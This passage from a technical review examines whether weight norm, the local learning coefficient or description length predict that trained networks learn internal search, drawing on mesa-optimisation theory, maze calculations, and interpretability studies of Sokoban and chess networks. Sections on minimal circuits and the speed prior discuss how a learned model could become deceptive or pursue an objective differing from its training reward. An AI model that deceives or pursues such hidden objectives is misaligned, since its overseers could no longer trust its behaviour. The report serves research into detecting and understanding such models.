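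Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared these changes with those of a Bayesian learner. As the Bayesian learner gets more data, the trade-off in the free energy formula changes which polygon has the most posterior weight. Gradient descent moves between polygons over time, with the amount of data fixed. They found that the same polygons are important in both cases, and that both learners go from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity.

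The similarity does not mean that one process causes the other, because gradient descent needs a path between the two regions and a Bayesian transition does not. The transitions also cannot test for a preference between solutions with equal loss, because the loss falls as the LLC rises.

An unreviewed forum post from 2026 reports less orderly results from 20 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Only about a quarter showed the expected plateau and sudden jump in the effective rank of the weights, from about 1.8 to 2. In runs with a clean jump, the estimated LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points of the same run. But the overall drift in the LLC was about three times larger in a setting with less sparse features, where the network stored just two features and no such jump occurred.

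This is a single study of a very small model, and drift over a whole run is a cruder measure than the change around a transition. The study also doesn't test the Bayesian theory, which doesn't predict that the LLC will stay constant when no new structure forms. But the result is a reason not to treat a change in the LLC as evidence that a network has acquired a new mechanism, especially if it comes from one run.

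### Why predicting test error is a different question

The largest comparisons of complexity measures test how well each one predicts performance on new data. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and calculated over 40 measures for each. Some measures of how flat the loss is around a solution were among the best predictors. Many norm-based measures predicted poorly, and some tended to be lower for networks that generalised worse.

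Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averaging over many settings can hide failures. They argued that a measure that explains generalisation should work in every setting, and found that none of the measures was reliable when judged by its worst results. Zhang, Reid and co-authors, in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), found that changing the optimiser could remove the correlation between flatness and test error. The probability of getting a function from random weights predicted test error more robustly.

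These comparisons do not directly show which measure training penalises. In the earlier regression example, gradient descent from zero finds the weights (1, 2), the perfect fit with the smallest norm. If the true weights are (0, 2.5), that solution makes larger errors on new data than a solution with a larger norm, but training still penalises the norm. The poor results for norms are therefore compatible with the theorems on implicit bias.

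A measure could also rank 10,000 trained networks perfectly by test error even if training did not favour low values of it, or if nearly all the networks had high values. The comparisons vary settings such as width and learning rate, then compute its correlation with test error across the resulting networks. To show that training favours low values, one would have to keep the training procedure fixed and show that, among solutions of equal loss, it reaches low values more often than chance. This requires a definition of chance, such as drawing random weights.

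Grokking has a similar problem, because every measure that changes with test accuracy will appear to explain it. Interventions are more informative. Truong and colleagues fixed the norm and found that networks still switched to the general method, and Varma and colleagues made a network switch back by removing training data. Holding the compressed size or the LLC fixed would be much harder, since neither has a simple formula that one can enforce after each training step.

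## Why the choice of measure changes the prediction about internal search

Grokking replaces a lookup solution with a general method, and internal search is one kind of general method. Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce internal search. Search can perform better when tasks vary widely, and it can shorten the description of a complex policy (a rule for choosing actions). Only the second reason depends on which complexity measure training penalises.

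### When varied tasks favour search

Hubinger and colleagues count optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning the network's behaviour directly, but it then has to divide them among the N tasks. It can also spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure, which adds x bits to whichever task the network faces. Each task then receives

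(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and x* is the value of x that makes this total largest, provided that f(x) is at most P.

The paper doesn't specify f. If f(x) = x², the total is largest at x* = N/2, as long as the N²/4 bits this requires don't exceed the P bits available. For larger N, training uses all P bits for search, so x* = √P. The table uses P = 10,000.

| Kinds of task, N | x* | Bits per task with search | Bits per task without search |
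|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search makes almost no difference with ten kinds of task, but a tenfold difference with 1,000.

These results depend on f. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent may never reach a search procedure if much of the procedure has to be in place before performance improves. A crude way to represent this is to add a constant 2,500 bits to f(x), and search then helps only when N is above 100. They also note that finite computing time limits x.

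In this model, search wins by performing better. The model therefore doesn't show what training prefers among solutions of equal loss.

### The maze example

The compression argument does apply to solutions that perform equally well. A network can store the details of a complex policy, or it can store a way of searching for that policy, which may take far fewer bits. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that must output a path through a maze. Writing down every turn of a long path takes many bits, but a program that finds a path through any maze is fairly short. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it might produce a search program even when the training data contain only one maze.

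They give no figures, so this report adds a calculation to their example, using assumed sizes. Suppose the path passes 1,000 junctions, with three ways to continue at each. Storing it takes 1,000 × log₂ 3, or about 1,585 bits. Suppose also that a search program takes 2,000 bits, which is 250 characters. For a single maze of this size, the stored path is shorter, and the search program would be shorter only if the path had at least 1,262 junctions. For two mazes, the stored paths take 3,170 bits, while the same 2,000-bit program solves both.

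But search takes longer to run. Suppose each wrong turning leads into a dead end 50 cells long. A program that tries the paths at each junction in random order takes one wrong turning per junction on average, so it visits about 51,000 cells. Reading out a stored path takes 1,000 steps. A penalty on running time therefore favours stored paths regardless of the number of mazes, provided that the program can recognise a maze quickly.

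Training could also penalise both length and time. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) describes search as having a shorter description but taking more time, so the result depends on how heavily training penalises each step relative to each bit. With 100 mazes, search saves 156,500 bits and adds 50,000 steps, so it has the lower total penalty if each step counts for less than about 3.1 bits. The post includes a guess, based on an admittedly vague intuition, that storing a fact usually incurs a smaller penalty than working it out again by search.

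### The same search inside a network

A feed-forward network needs another layer for every repeated step, which changes the comparison. The assumed maze has 101,000 cells. A network can search it by spreading a mark outwards from the exit, one cell per layer, until the mark reaches the start after about 1,000 layers. Updating a cell at each layer takes five weights, one for its own old state and one for each of its four neighbours, not counting the weights that read the walls and trace the route back. A network that has memorised a path can set each of the 1,000 turns with one weight.

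| What is counted | Stored paths | Search | Mazes needed before search costs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length in bits | 1,585 per maze | 2,000 | 2 |
| Weights, if cells and layers share them | 1,000 per maze | 5 | 1 |
| Weights, if only cells share them | 1,000 per maze | 5,000 | 6 |
| Weights, if only layers share them | 1,000 per maze | 505,000 | 506 |
| Weights, with no sharing | 1,000 per maze | 505 million | About 505,000 |
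| Steps, taken one at a time | 1,000 | About 51,000 | Never |

The figures for stored paths leave out the weights that recognise which maze the network has been given, so they understate the complexity of lookup.

The four rows of weights describe the same search. If layers can't share weights, the search needs 1,000 times as many weights, because each of its 1,000 steps needs its own copy. An ordinary transformer shares weights between positions in its input but not between layers, so it most resembles the row with 5,000 weights. A recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step. Hubinger and colleagues likewise expect weight sharing and recurrence to make mesa-optimisers more likely.

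Carlsmith makes the same distinction in general terms. His "re-writing simplicity" is the length of the program needed to rewrite a network's algorithm in a language like Python. His "parameter simplicity" is roughly the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. In the maze example, the rewritten search is always about 2,000 bits long, but the number of weights ranges from 5 to 505 million.

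Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity because it doesn't depend on the choice of programming language and concerns a resource that SGD has to work with. A network that needs fewer parameters for one job can use the rest to do better at others. This reason for SGD to favour simplicity is also about performance, so it should matter most for networks that are short of capacity.

### Can the smallest circuit search?

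Repeated steps also add gates to a Boolean circuit. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that the smallest or shallowest circuit for a problem cannot be a mesa-optimiser. They reason that a penalty on computation favours finding useful heuristics during training over having the network find them when it runs.

In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano had asked a related question, whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", a system that solves the problem only because doing so serves the system's own goals. He suspected that it can't, because a daemon has to work out whether to solve the problem, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning. But it is difficult to prove that a smaller circuit always exists. If a daemon's workings are scrambled thoroughly enough, no efficient procedure can extract the useful part, which rules out most of the obvious proofs.

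Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit can behave deceptively. Some tasks, such as classifying an image, supply a set of labelled examples with each input. The smallest circuit that handles many such tasks may train a model on the examples and then run it. Such a circuit contains a learning procedure, which is a kind of search. If that procedure produces a deceptive model for even one task, the circuit is deceptive on that task. Keeping the whole circuit small does not prevent this, because the learning procedure inside it need not search for small circuits.

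A commenter objected that the smallest circuit would contain the result of the search, not the search. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good image classifier directly, but the smallest circuit exists whether or not anyone can find it. Hubinger replied that a lookup table grows with every new task, while a learning procedure does not. He suggested, for example, that gradient descent would be hard to beat at minimising an arbitrary convex function. The commenter accepted that a table would be impractical for unlimited inputs, but still expected the best solution to be a set of good heuristics.

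The maze example supports both sides to some extent. Storing the paths takes the smallest circuit for a few known mazes, but a small circuit that solves every maze that fits on the grid needs a general method. That method need not be search. One can solve a maze without loops by repeatedly blocking every cell that has only one open way out, except the start and the exit, until the dead ends are gone and only the path remains. This procedure never generates or evaluates a candidate path. With dead ends of 50 cells, it takes 50 steps, compared with 1,000 for the spreading mark, so its circuit could be much smaller.

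The compression argument has the same weakness, because it compares search with stored answers but not with other general methods that have short programs, such as blocking dead ends.

Another commenter noticed that the formal part of Hubinger's argument never uses the definition of deception. This part shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then the smallest circuit for a single combined task has it too. "Is deceptive" could therefore be replaced with "searches internally", but the argument would then require the premise that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks searches internally, which is the point in dispute.

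Whether a network searches and whether it deceives are separate questions, since a searching network may pursue the objective its developers intended. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares one honest program with two deceptive ones, and concludes that a well-chosen penalty on running time favours the honest one. Because all three programs use the same search routine, this conclusion is not evidence about whether training produces search.

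Carlsmith makes a similar comparison between models that have the same search procedure and differ only in their goals. He estimates that choosing the goal that is simplest to specify, out of 2⁵⁰ possible concepts, would save at most about 50 parameters in a trillion-parameter network. In the maze example, the choice between search and storage can make a difference of millions of weights.

### A fixed amount of computation

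In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov objects to the compression argument. Programmers often want the shortest program that works and care less about how long it takes to run. Training a network instead adjusts the parameters of a fixed computation, with perhaps 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation the network uses for search is unavailable for a better direct policy. Vendrov concludes that gradient descent is much less likely to produce search than many people believe.

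In this setting, the architecture limits running time, and training cannot reduce it. The maze search needs about 505,000 multiplications per step, well within Vendrov's budget, but its 1,000 steps exceed the limit of 50, while blocking dead ends just fits.

Vendrov allows that search may still appear in environments with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Vendrov also allows that future training methods might favour short descriptions more strongly, as evolution does by selecting genes that specify the brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues make the same comparison, and note that deep learning sets the weights directly rather than through a bottleneck like the genome. Vendrov's argument leaves open whether training produces systems that, like a thermostat, steer towards a goal without comparing candidates.

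The forum writer johnswentworth replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that good search evaluates few complete plans. Someone planning a shopping trip, for example, first finds a free hour and then picks a nearby shop. Many problems can be solved in the same way, by ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem and using its solution as a guide. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which indicates where to look first. Search can also call itself on subproblems, so one procedure that accepts any goal can replace many specialised ones.

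Vendrov agreed that general methods for generating heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A*, a standard path-finding algorithm that uses such heuristics. But he thought reusing search on subproblems would favour it only in recurrent networks, and most transformers are not recurrent. He still rejected the compression argument because he thought weight decay favours small weights rather than short programs.

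They also use the word "search" differently. For johnswentworth, it covers any process that accepts a wide range of goals and returns plans that achieve them. Vendrov uses it only for processes that evaluate many candidates, so he excludes Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations directly. The definition in the opening section also requires candidates, so a network could plan in johnswentworth's sense without searching internally under that definition. *Searching for Search* (2022) argues that researchers don't yet know what the word should cover.

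### Parameter count and small weights

Parameter count alone doesn't predict whether a network will learn internal search, because the architecture fixes the count before training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that size could still matter in two opposing ways. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including search, but a smaller network has to compress its policy more to perform well, which could also favour search.

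If training penalises the weight norm, the prediction about internal search depends on whether the network can reuse its weights. In the comments on johnswentworth's post, Lucius Bushnaq suggested that a low norm and a short description might be nearly equivalent. Vendrov replied that his view depended on whether this was true.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, has since proved a version of it for looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly for as long as they need. Each weight in these networks is a multiple of a small number δ, up to a fixed maximum. Consider the smallest squared weight norm of any such network that computes a function f, and divide it by δ². As the length K(f) of the shortest program for f increases, the ratio between this quantity and

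K(f)/log₂ K(f)

approaches 1.

If every nonzero weight has size δ, the squared norm divided by δ² is the number of nonzero weights. The logarithm appears because the position of a nonzero weight also carries information. For example, choosing one connection out of a million takes about 20 bits, so a function whose shortest program is a million bits long needs about 50,000 nonzero weights.

Musat proves this by converting programs into networks and networks into programs. A network can store a program in the pattern of its nonzero weights and then simulate a computer that runs it. A program can list a network's nonzero weights and simulate the network. If a lookup network had close to the smallest norm possible for a task, it could therefore be converted into a lookup program of close to the shortest length possible for that task. So if every lookup program for the task is much longer than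 some search program, every lookup network must have a larger norm than the searching network with the smallest norm. A strong enough preference for small weights in looped networks would then favour search over lookup, as a preference for short programs does.

The theorem describes the best possible network for very complex functions, but Musat does not analyse whether training finds it. The maze program is too short for the theorem to be useful, because simulating a computer could take more weights than storing 2,000 bits.

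The theorem also does not show that short programs fill more of parameter space. Musat considers increasingly wide looped networks with weights drawn independently at random. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the probability of a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost all the networks never produce any output. Musat leaves open whether random draws in the first case could still favour short programs in some other way.

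For networks that do not loop, Musat refers to Jacot, whose measure tracks circuit size and so increases each time a step is repeated. Jacot's measure is not the ordinary weight norm, but the contrast with looped networks suggests that the same preference for small weights could favour search much more in a looped network than in one with separate weights for each layer.

A language model that writes out its reasoning may count as a looped network because it uses the same weights to produce every token. Musat expects the theorem to hold for most looped architectures that can run any program, but proves it only for the looped transformer described above.

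### The local learning coefficient

johnswentworth also presents the compression argument in terms of volume. An algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it fills more of parameter space and training is more likely to find it. The free energy formula supports this for a Bayesian learner, because a completely free direction adds nothing to λ.

Vendrov objected that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, should then compress to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. He said that in practice, models shrink to about half their size before performance drops dramatically. Bushnaq answered that half the directions being free would already be a very large advantage. He added that a free direction can involve many weights at once, so it might not make any single weight removable.

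Even so, search and lookup can have the same LLC, as in a network trained on just one maze. Suppose the network gives each of the 1,000 turns as a number, with squared error as the loss, and each output includes a bias (a constant that training adjusts). For any setting of the other weights, exactly one setting of the biases gives the right path, and the loss rises quadratically as any bias moves away from that setting. Every perfect fit therefore has an LLC of 500, whether the network searches or has memorised the path. Yet Hubinger and colleagues think that a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce search in this case.

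With more mazes, λ depends on the architecture. A lookup table with 1,000 separate weights for each maze has λ = 500 per maze, or 3,000 for six mazes. A search network with 5,000 weights has λ of at most 2,500, since λ can't exceed half the parameter count. But these are different architectures. In a single network large enough for either solution, weights that the search doesn't use may have to stay near zero so that they don't disturb the output. Those weights would add to the searching solution's λ, so counting only the weights it uses doesn't show which solution has the lower λ.

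*From SLT to AIT* (2025) explains when volume favours short programs. Among bit strings of a fixed length, a short program takes up more of the space because the unused bits at the end can have any value. If the strings are long enough, a 2,000-bit search program takes up 2^13,850 times as much of the space as a 15,850-bit program that stores ten paths. Search would have a similar advantage in a neural network if the network could imitate an ordinary computer without losing much parameter volume.

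The post conjectures that this is false for some architectures, since its definition of a neural network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials. The claim might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can simulate a computer with limited time and memory. The post reports an attempt to prove this, which was harder than expected.

Murfet raised the same issue for Bayesian learning in general in a comment on johnswentworth's post. He asked whether any statistical principle makes general-purpose search tend to dominate the posterior when the data consist of sequences of different lengths. Without such a principle, or a calculation for a particular architecture, we can't use a preference for low λ to predict anything about internal search.

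## What has been measured in networks that plan or search

Where theory gives no prediction, researchers can compute the complexity measures on trained networks and check whether networks that search score differently. This requires networks whose internal computation researchers already understand. Some of the best candidates solve puzzles or play board games.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and co-authors introduced a recurrent network that plays it well, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them with the same weights at every square. The version described here has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. It learns by model-free reinforcement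 learning, with rewards for solving levels but no built-in model of the game or search procedure.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in such an agent. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. One probe used the 32 numbers at a square to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square, or that it never would. Another did the same for the agent's own movements. Both were far more accurate than probes that read the board itself, and their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

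A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's activity. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

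| Route altered | Patterns added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Each kind had 200 levels, but these were rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so the sample is less varied than it looks.

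The probes also showed the agent forming plans by extending routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some levels, it replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one. Bush and colleagues compare this process to parallel bidirectional search. In checkpoints from the first 50 million training steps, the agent reliably benefited from extra thinking time only once its plans could be decoded well with the probes. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is weaker because it comes from individual examples.

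### Having a plan and searching for one

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish a plan (a sequence of future actions) from a search that compares several plans. They trained a DRC, a type of recurrent network, with 1.29 million parameters and found strong evidence of plans. A probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When they altered the network's activity to match a different box direction, the agent's action changed accordingly in 49.3% of cases. In 82.5% of cases, this worked for at least one of the three alternative directions.

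They found little sign of search. They probed for a value for each plan and did not find one, and the levels where the agent needed more thinking time were not the ones where A* examines more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not compare several plans before choosing one.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, examined the same network's weights and concluded, unlike the earlier paper, that one can read the plan without a probe. The network's three layers hold 96 numbers, called channels, for each square, and 59 of these channels directly represent planned movement in some direction. Erasing what these 59 had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the 59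 reduced it by 41.3%.

The weights show how the network builds its plan:

1. *Start.* Weights that read the board place activity next to boxes and targets.
2. *Extend.* Recurrent weights spread this activity along the grid, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. *Prune.* Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it.
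4. *Select.* Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

On a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first and one soon died out. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser whose learned objective differs slightly from the training reward. The reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for every move, but the activity along a route does not depend on its length, and the agent picks short routes because they connect to the target sooner.

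Pruning alone resembles blocking dead ends in a maze, which is not search. The selection step is closer to search as defined here, because the network holds two candidate routes at once and keeps one. But the evaluation is crude and seems to depend mostly on whether a route connects and how soon. Someone who requires search to assign an explicit value to each plan could accept all of these findings and still deny that the agent searches.

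*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that networks trained on mazes or chess would not repeatedly apply the same procedure the way human-designed optimisers do. The Sokoban agent comes close to doing this, since it extends its routes with the same weights at every pass. But the essay is mainly about networks without recurrence, and says its arguments would need rethinking for more recurrent ones.

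### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It chooses a move in a single pass and treats each square of the board as a language model treats a token.

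They wanted positions in which rules of thumb would not be enough. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. They then replaced the activity at one square in one layer with the activity from a slightly altered position, and measured the effect on the probability of the right move. (They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's next turn.)

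The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activity in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from this square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. One attention head in a later layer often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

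These results show that Leela represents a good continuation and uses it, but not that it compares continuations. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the analysis to seven moves ahead and reports evidence of several alternative lines. It also finds that the look-ahead behaviour varies greatly between positions.

The choice of puzzles also affects the results. In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, and they suggest that some of the parts they found in the network may specialise in sacrifices.

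Look-ahead also may not determine the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these analyses on what it calls "forgotten puzzles" to test whether look-ahead fails there or something overrides it, and argues that learned priors can override it. A network can therefore have a look-ahead mechanism even in positions where its output doesn't show it.

Leela also gives a rough idea of how many weights a network without recurrence uses to repeat a step. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 attention heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves, spread fairly evenly through the layers. Together they make up more than a fifth of the network's 360 heads. If these heads help work out the consequences of future moves, as Jenner and colleagues propose, then Leela holds many near-copies of the same operation, and a measure computed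 from its weights would count each copy.

Explanations this detailed are harder to obtain for large language models. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) point out that each explanation Lindsey and co-authors gave for the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku holds for only one prompt, whereas an analysis of weights applies to every input.

### Two Sokoban agents with similar scores

The Sokoban experiments contain something close to a controlled comparison. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has no recurrence and so can't use extra thinking time. It learned more slowly, but at the right checkpoints the two agents solve similar shares of levels:

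| | DRC after 100 million steps | ResNet after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test levels solved | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Medium-difficulty levels solved | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| All parameters | 1.29 million | 3.07 million |
| Parameters outside the output layers | 0.46 million | 1.43 million |

The last row follows from the published layer sizes. Nearly two thirds of the DRC's parameters are in the output layers, which turn activity at the board's squares into a choice of move. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these layers with probes and a simple averaging rule, and the agent could still solve some levels, including ones larger than any in its training data. The total parameter count therefore has little to do with how the agent builds plans.

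This doesn't show that planning needs fewer parameters, since the researchers chose both architectures in advance. The ResNet is also not a planning-free control, because a probe on its activity predicted future box moves about as well as the probe on the DRC's did, and its plans improved from the early to the middle layers. Two networks that solve the same share of levels may also make different moves, or even solve different levels.

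### A general method that gives way to a specialised one

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measures the local learning coefficient (LLC) for two well-understood methods in one architecture. The networks do not plan, but the study shows how methods can be compared by complexity.

Each input is a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight numbers. A hidden task t, also eight numbers, relates them by y = t·x plus random noise with variance σ² = 0.125. The transformer has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs in the sequence. During training, every sequence uses one of M fixed tasks. Earlier work by Raventós and co-authors had identified two methods that transformers approximate in this setting:

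- *The general method* is ridge regression. It collects the earlier inputs in a matrix X and the earlier outputs in Y, and estimates the task as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY. It does not depend on the M training tasks.
- *The specialised method* stores the M tasks. It gives each one a weight proportional to e^(−E/2σ²), where E is the task's total squared error on the earlier pairs, and averages the tasks using these weights.

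For example, suppose each task is a single number, the training tasks are 1 and −1, and the only earlier pair is x = 1, y = 0.8. The specialised method gives almost all the weight to the task 1, because its squared error is 0.04, compared with 3.24 for −1. The general method estimates 0.8/1.125, or about 0.71. The specialised estimate is better if the sequence uses one of the two training tasks. But if the task is a new one, 0.8, the general estimate will approach 0.8 as more pairs arrive, while the specialised one will stay near 1.

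Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, without weight decay. The number of training tasks determined the outcome:

| Training tasks, M | During training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Goes straight to the specialised method | Specialised |
| 6 and 8 | Moves partly towards the general method first | Specialised |
| 16 to 128 | Approaches the general method, then leaves it | Specialised |
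| 182 and 256 | Approaches the general method, then moves partly away | Between the two |
| 362 or more | Goes to the general method and stays | General |

With 16 tasks, the network did best on new tasks after about 2,600 steps, and with 128 tasks, after about 14,700. In both cases it then got worse at them as it specialised.

They explain this with the trade-off in the free energy formula. The specialised method always has the lower loss on the training tasks, but its advantage shrinks as M grows, because many stored tasks resemble the continuous range that the general method assumes. Storing more tasks should also raise the specialised method's LLC. For intermediate M, a Bayesian learner would therefore start with the simpler general method and switch to the specialised one once it had enough data.

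The estimates mostly agree. In fully trained networks that use the specialised method, the LLC increases with M. It starts below the general method's LLC and overtakes it at about the number of tasks where the temporary general phase appears. But it levels off above 32 tasks. One would expect it to keep rising, because the specialised method has to store 8M numbers (256 for 32 tasks and 1,024 for 128). Carroll and colleagues suspect that the trained networks only approximate the specialised method.

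The study does not test what training favours at equal loss, because the two methods have different losses. It also compares the LLCs of networks trained on different numbers of tasks, not of two solutions to the same problem. Carroll and colleagues also tracked the LLC within single runs. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, it jumped at around the time the network began to specialise. For larger intermediate values, the jump was less clear or absent, possibly because a general fall in the LLC late in training hid it.

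The theory also predicts that the general method should always be replaced eventually, but with 362 or more tasks it never was. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible explanations, namely limited capacity, too little training, a loss of flexibility late in training, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning, but do not settle on one.

### A general method need not search

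Neither formula generates actions or plans. According to Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), von Oswald and co-authors argue that transformers that perform regression in this way are mesa-optimisers, since they minimise a regression loss internally. Taufeeque and colleagues object that this isn't agentic behaviour. The ridge formula amounts to solving a set of linear equations, and Vendrov excludes one standard way of doing that from his definition of search.

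A transformer might instead reach the same answer by improving an estimate step by step. In the comments on *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, one reader cited an experiment in which a probe could recover the estimated task from a transformer's activity, apparently more accurately in later layers. The essay's side considered the evidence for gradient descent inside transformers inconclusive. Even if transformers do perform gradient descent internally, it counts as search only if successive versions of one estimate are separate candidates.

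The specialised method looks more like search than the general one. It scores every stored task against the evidence and gives most of the weight to the best, although its candidates are explanations of the data rather than actions. With enough tasks, it also has the higher LLC. So "general", "simple" and "searching" are not equivalent, and a fall in the LLC is not a sign of search. Carroll and colleagues compared the transformers with the two formulas mainly by their outputs, so the transformers' internal steps may differ from both.

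### Why one number may not identify search

A threshold on some measure would not be a reliable test for search, because the measure can also change with the difficulty of the task. In the regression study, the LLC of the specialised method changes with the number of tasks, although the formula stays the same. The weight norm has a similar problem. Taufeeque and colleagues got a Sokoban agent trained on 10 × 10 levels to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend its routes by 1.4. This nearly doubles the squared norm of those weights, but the agent still builds routes in the same way.

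Different methods can also have the same LLC. The specialised method's LLC starts below the general method's and ends above it, so the two must be nearly equal at some number of tasks. The maze example in the previous section has the same problem, since search and a memorised path both have an LLC of exactly 500.

The loss and the architecture also affect the LLC, as the Pythia and modular addition experiments showed. Carroll and colleagues note that an LLC is meaningful only for a network that implements the ridge formula, not for the formula itself. Their estimator settings differ greatly from those of the Pythia study, so the two sets of estimates aren't directly comparable.

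Despite these problems, networks can still be compared under matched conditions. If two networks have the same architecture, data and loss, a difference between them must have another cause, and the method they use is an obvious candidate.

### Measuring parts of a network on chosen data

A more specific measurement might avoid some of these problems. Wang and colleagues estimated a separate LLC for each attention head and also changed the data used to measure the loss. The result measures how precisely one part of the network has to be set to do well on one kind of input.

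Two attention heads both ran the induction algorithm and had nearly identical LLCs on general text at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code, then checked by switching off each head in turn. The examples on which the model's predictions worsened most without this head tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

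One could do the same with Leela by comparing the head that carries information between future moves on positions that need look-ahead and on positions that don't. In the Sokoban agent, one could measure the route-extending weights on levels with short solutions and on levels with long ones. If these parts perform search, their weights should need to be set more precisely on the positions and levels where search matters.

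Such a result could have other explanations. A head that specialised in recognising sacrifices would also matter more on Leela's hard puzzles, since most of them probably involve a sacrifice. The definition also assumes the weights are at a minimum of the loss on the chosen data, which training on a broad mixture doesn't guarantee. The measurement can show where a network stores what it needs for certain inputs, but identifying the computation would require probes and interventions.

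### An experiment that could decide the matter

Testing whether any measure separates search from other methods requires pairs of networks that behave identically but differ internally in a known way. Researchers could build such pairs for small mazes.

1. *Choose a task with one right answer.* Use mazes without loops, each with 60 open cells. Only one direct path joins the start and the exit, so any two methods that solve every maze give the same outputs.
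2. *Teach two methods to the same architecture.* Give a recurrent network 120 steps per maze. Train one copy to imitate a depth-first search, which extends a candidate path, checks whether it is stuck and backs up if so. Train another to imitate the blocking of dead ends. The search crosses each of the 59 connections at most twice, so it needs at most 118 steps. Blocking removes at least one cell per step and needs at most 58.
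3. *Remove the guidance.* Continue training both copies on the final path alone, with the same optimiser and data, until their losses match. In the earlier free energy example, a loss difference of only 0.01 could cancel a difference of 10 in the LLC, so the losses should agree to within 0.001 or better.
4. *Check that each method has survived.* In the searching copy, find the current candidate with a probe and mark it as stuck. The network should back up and try another branch. The blocking copy should have no such candidate to find.
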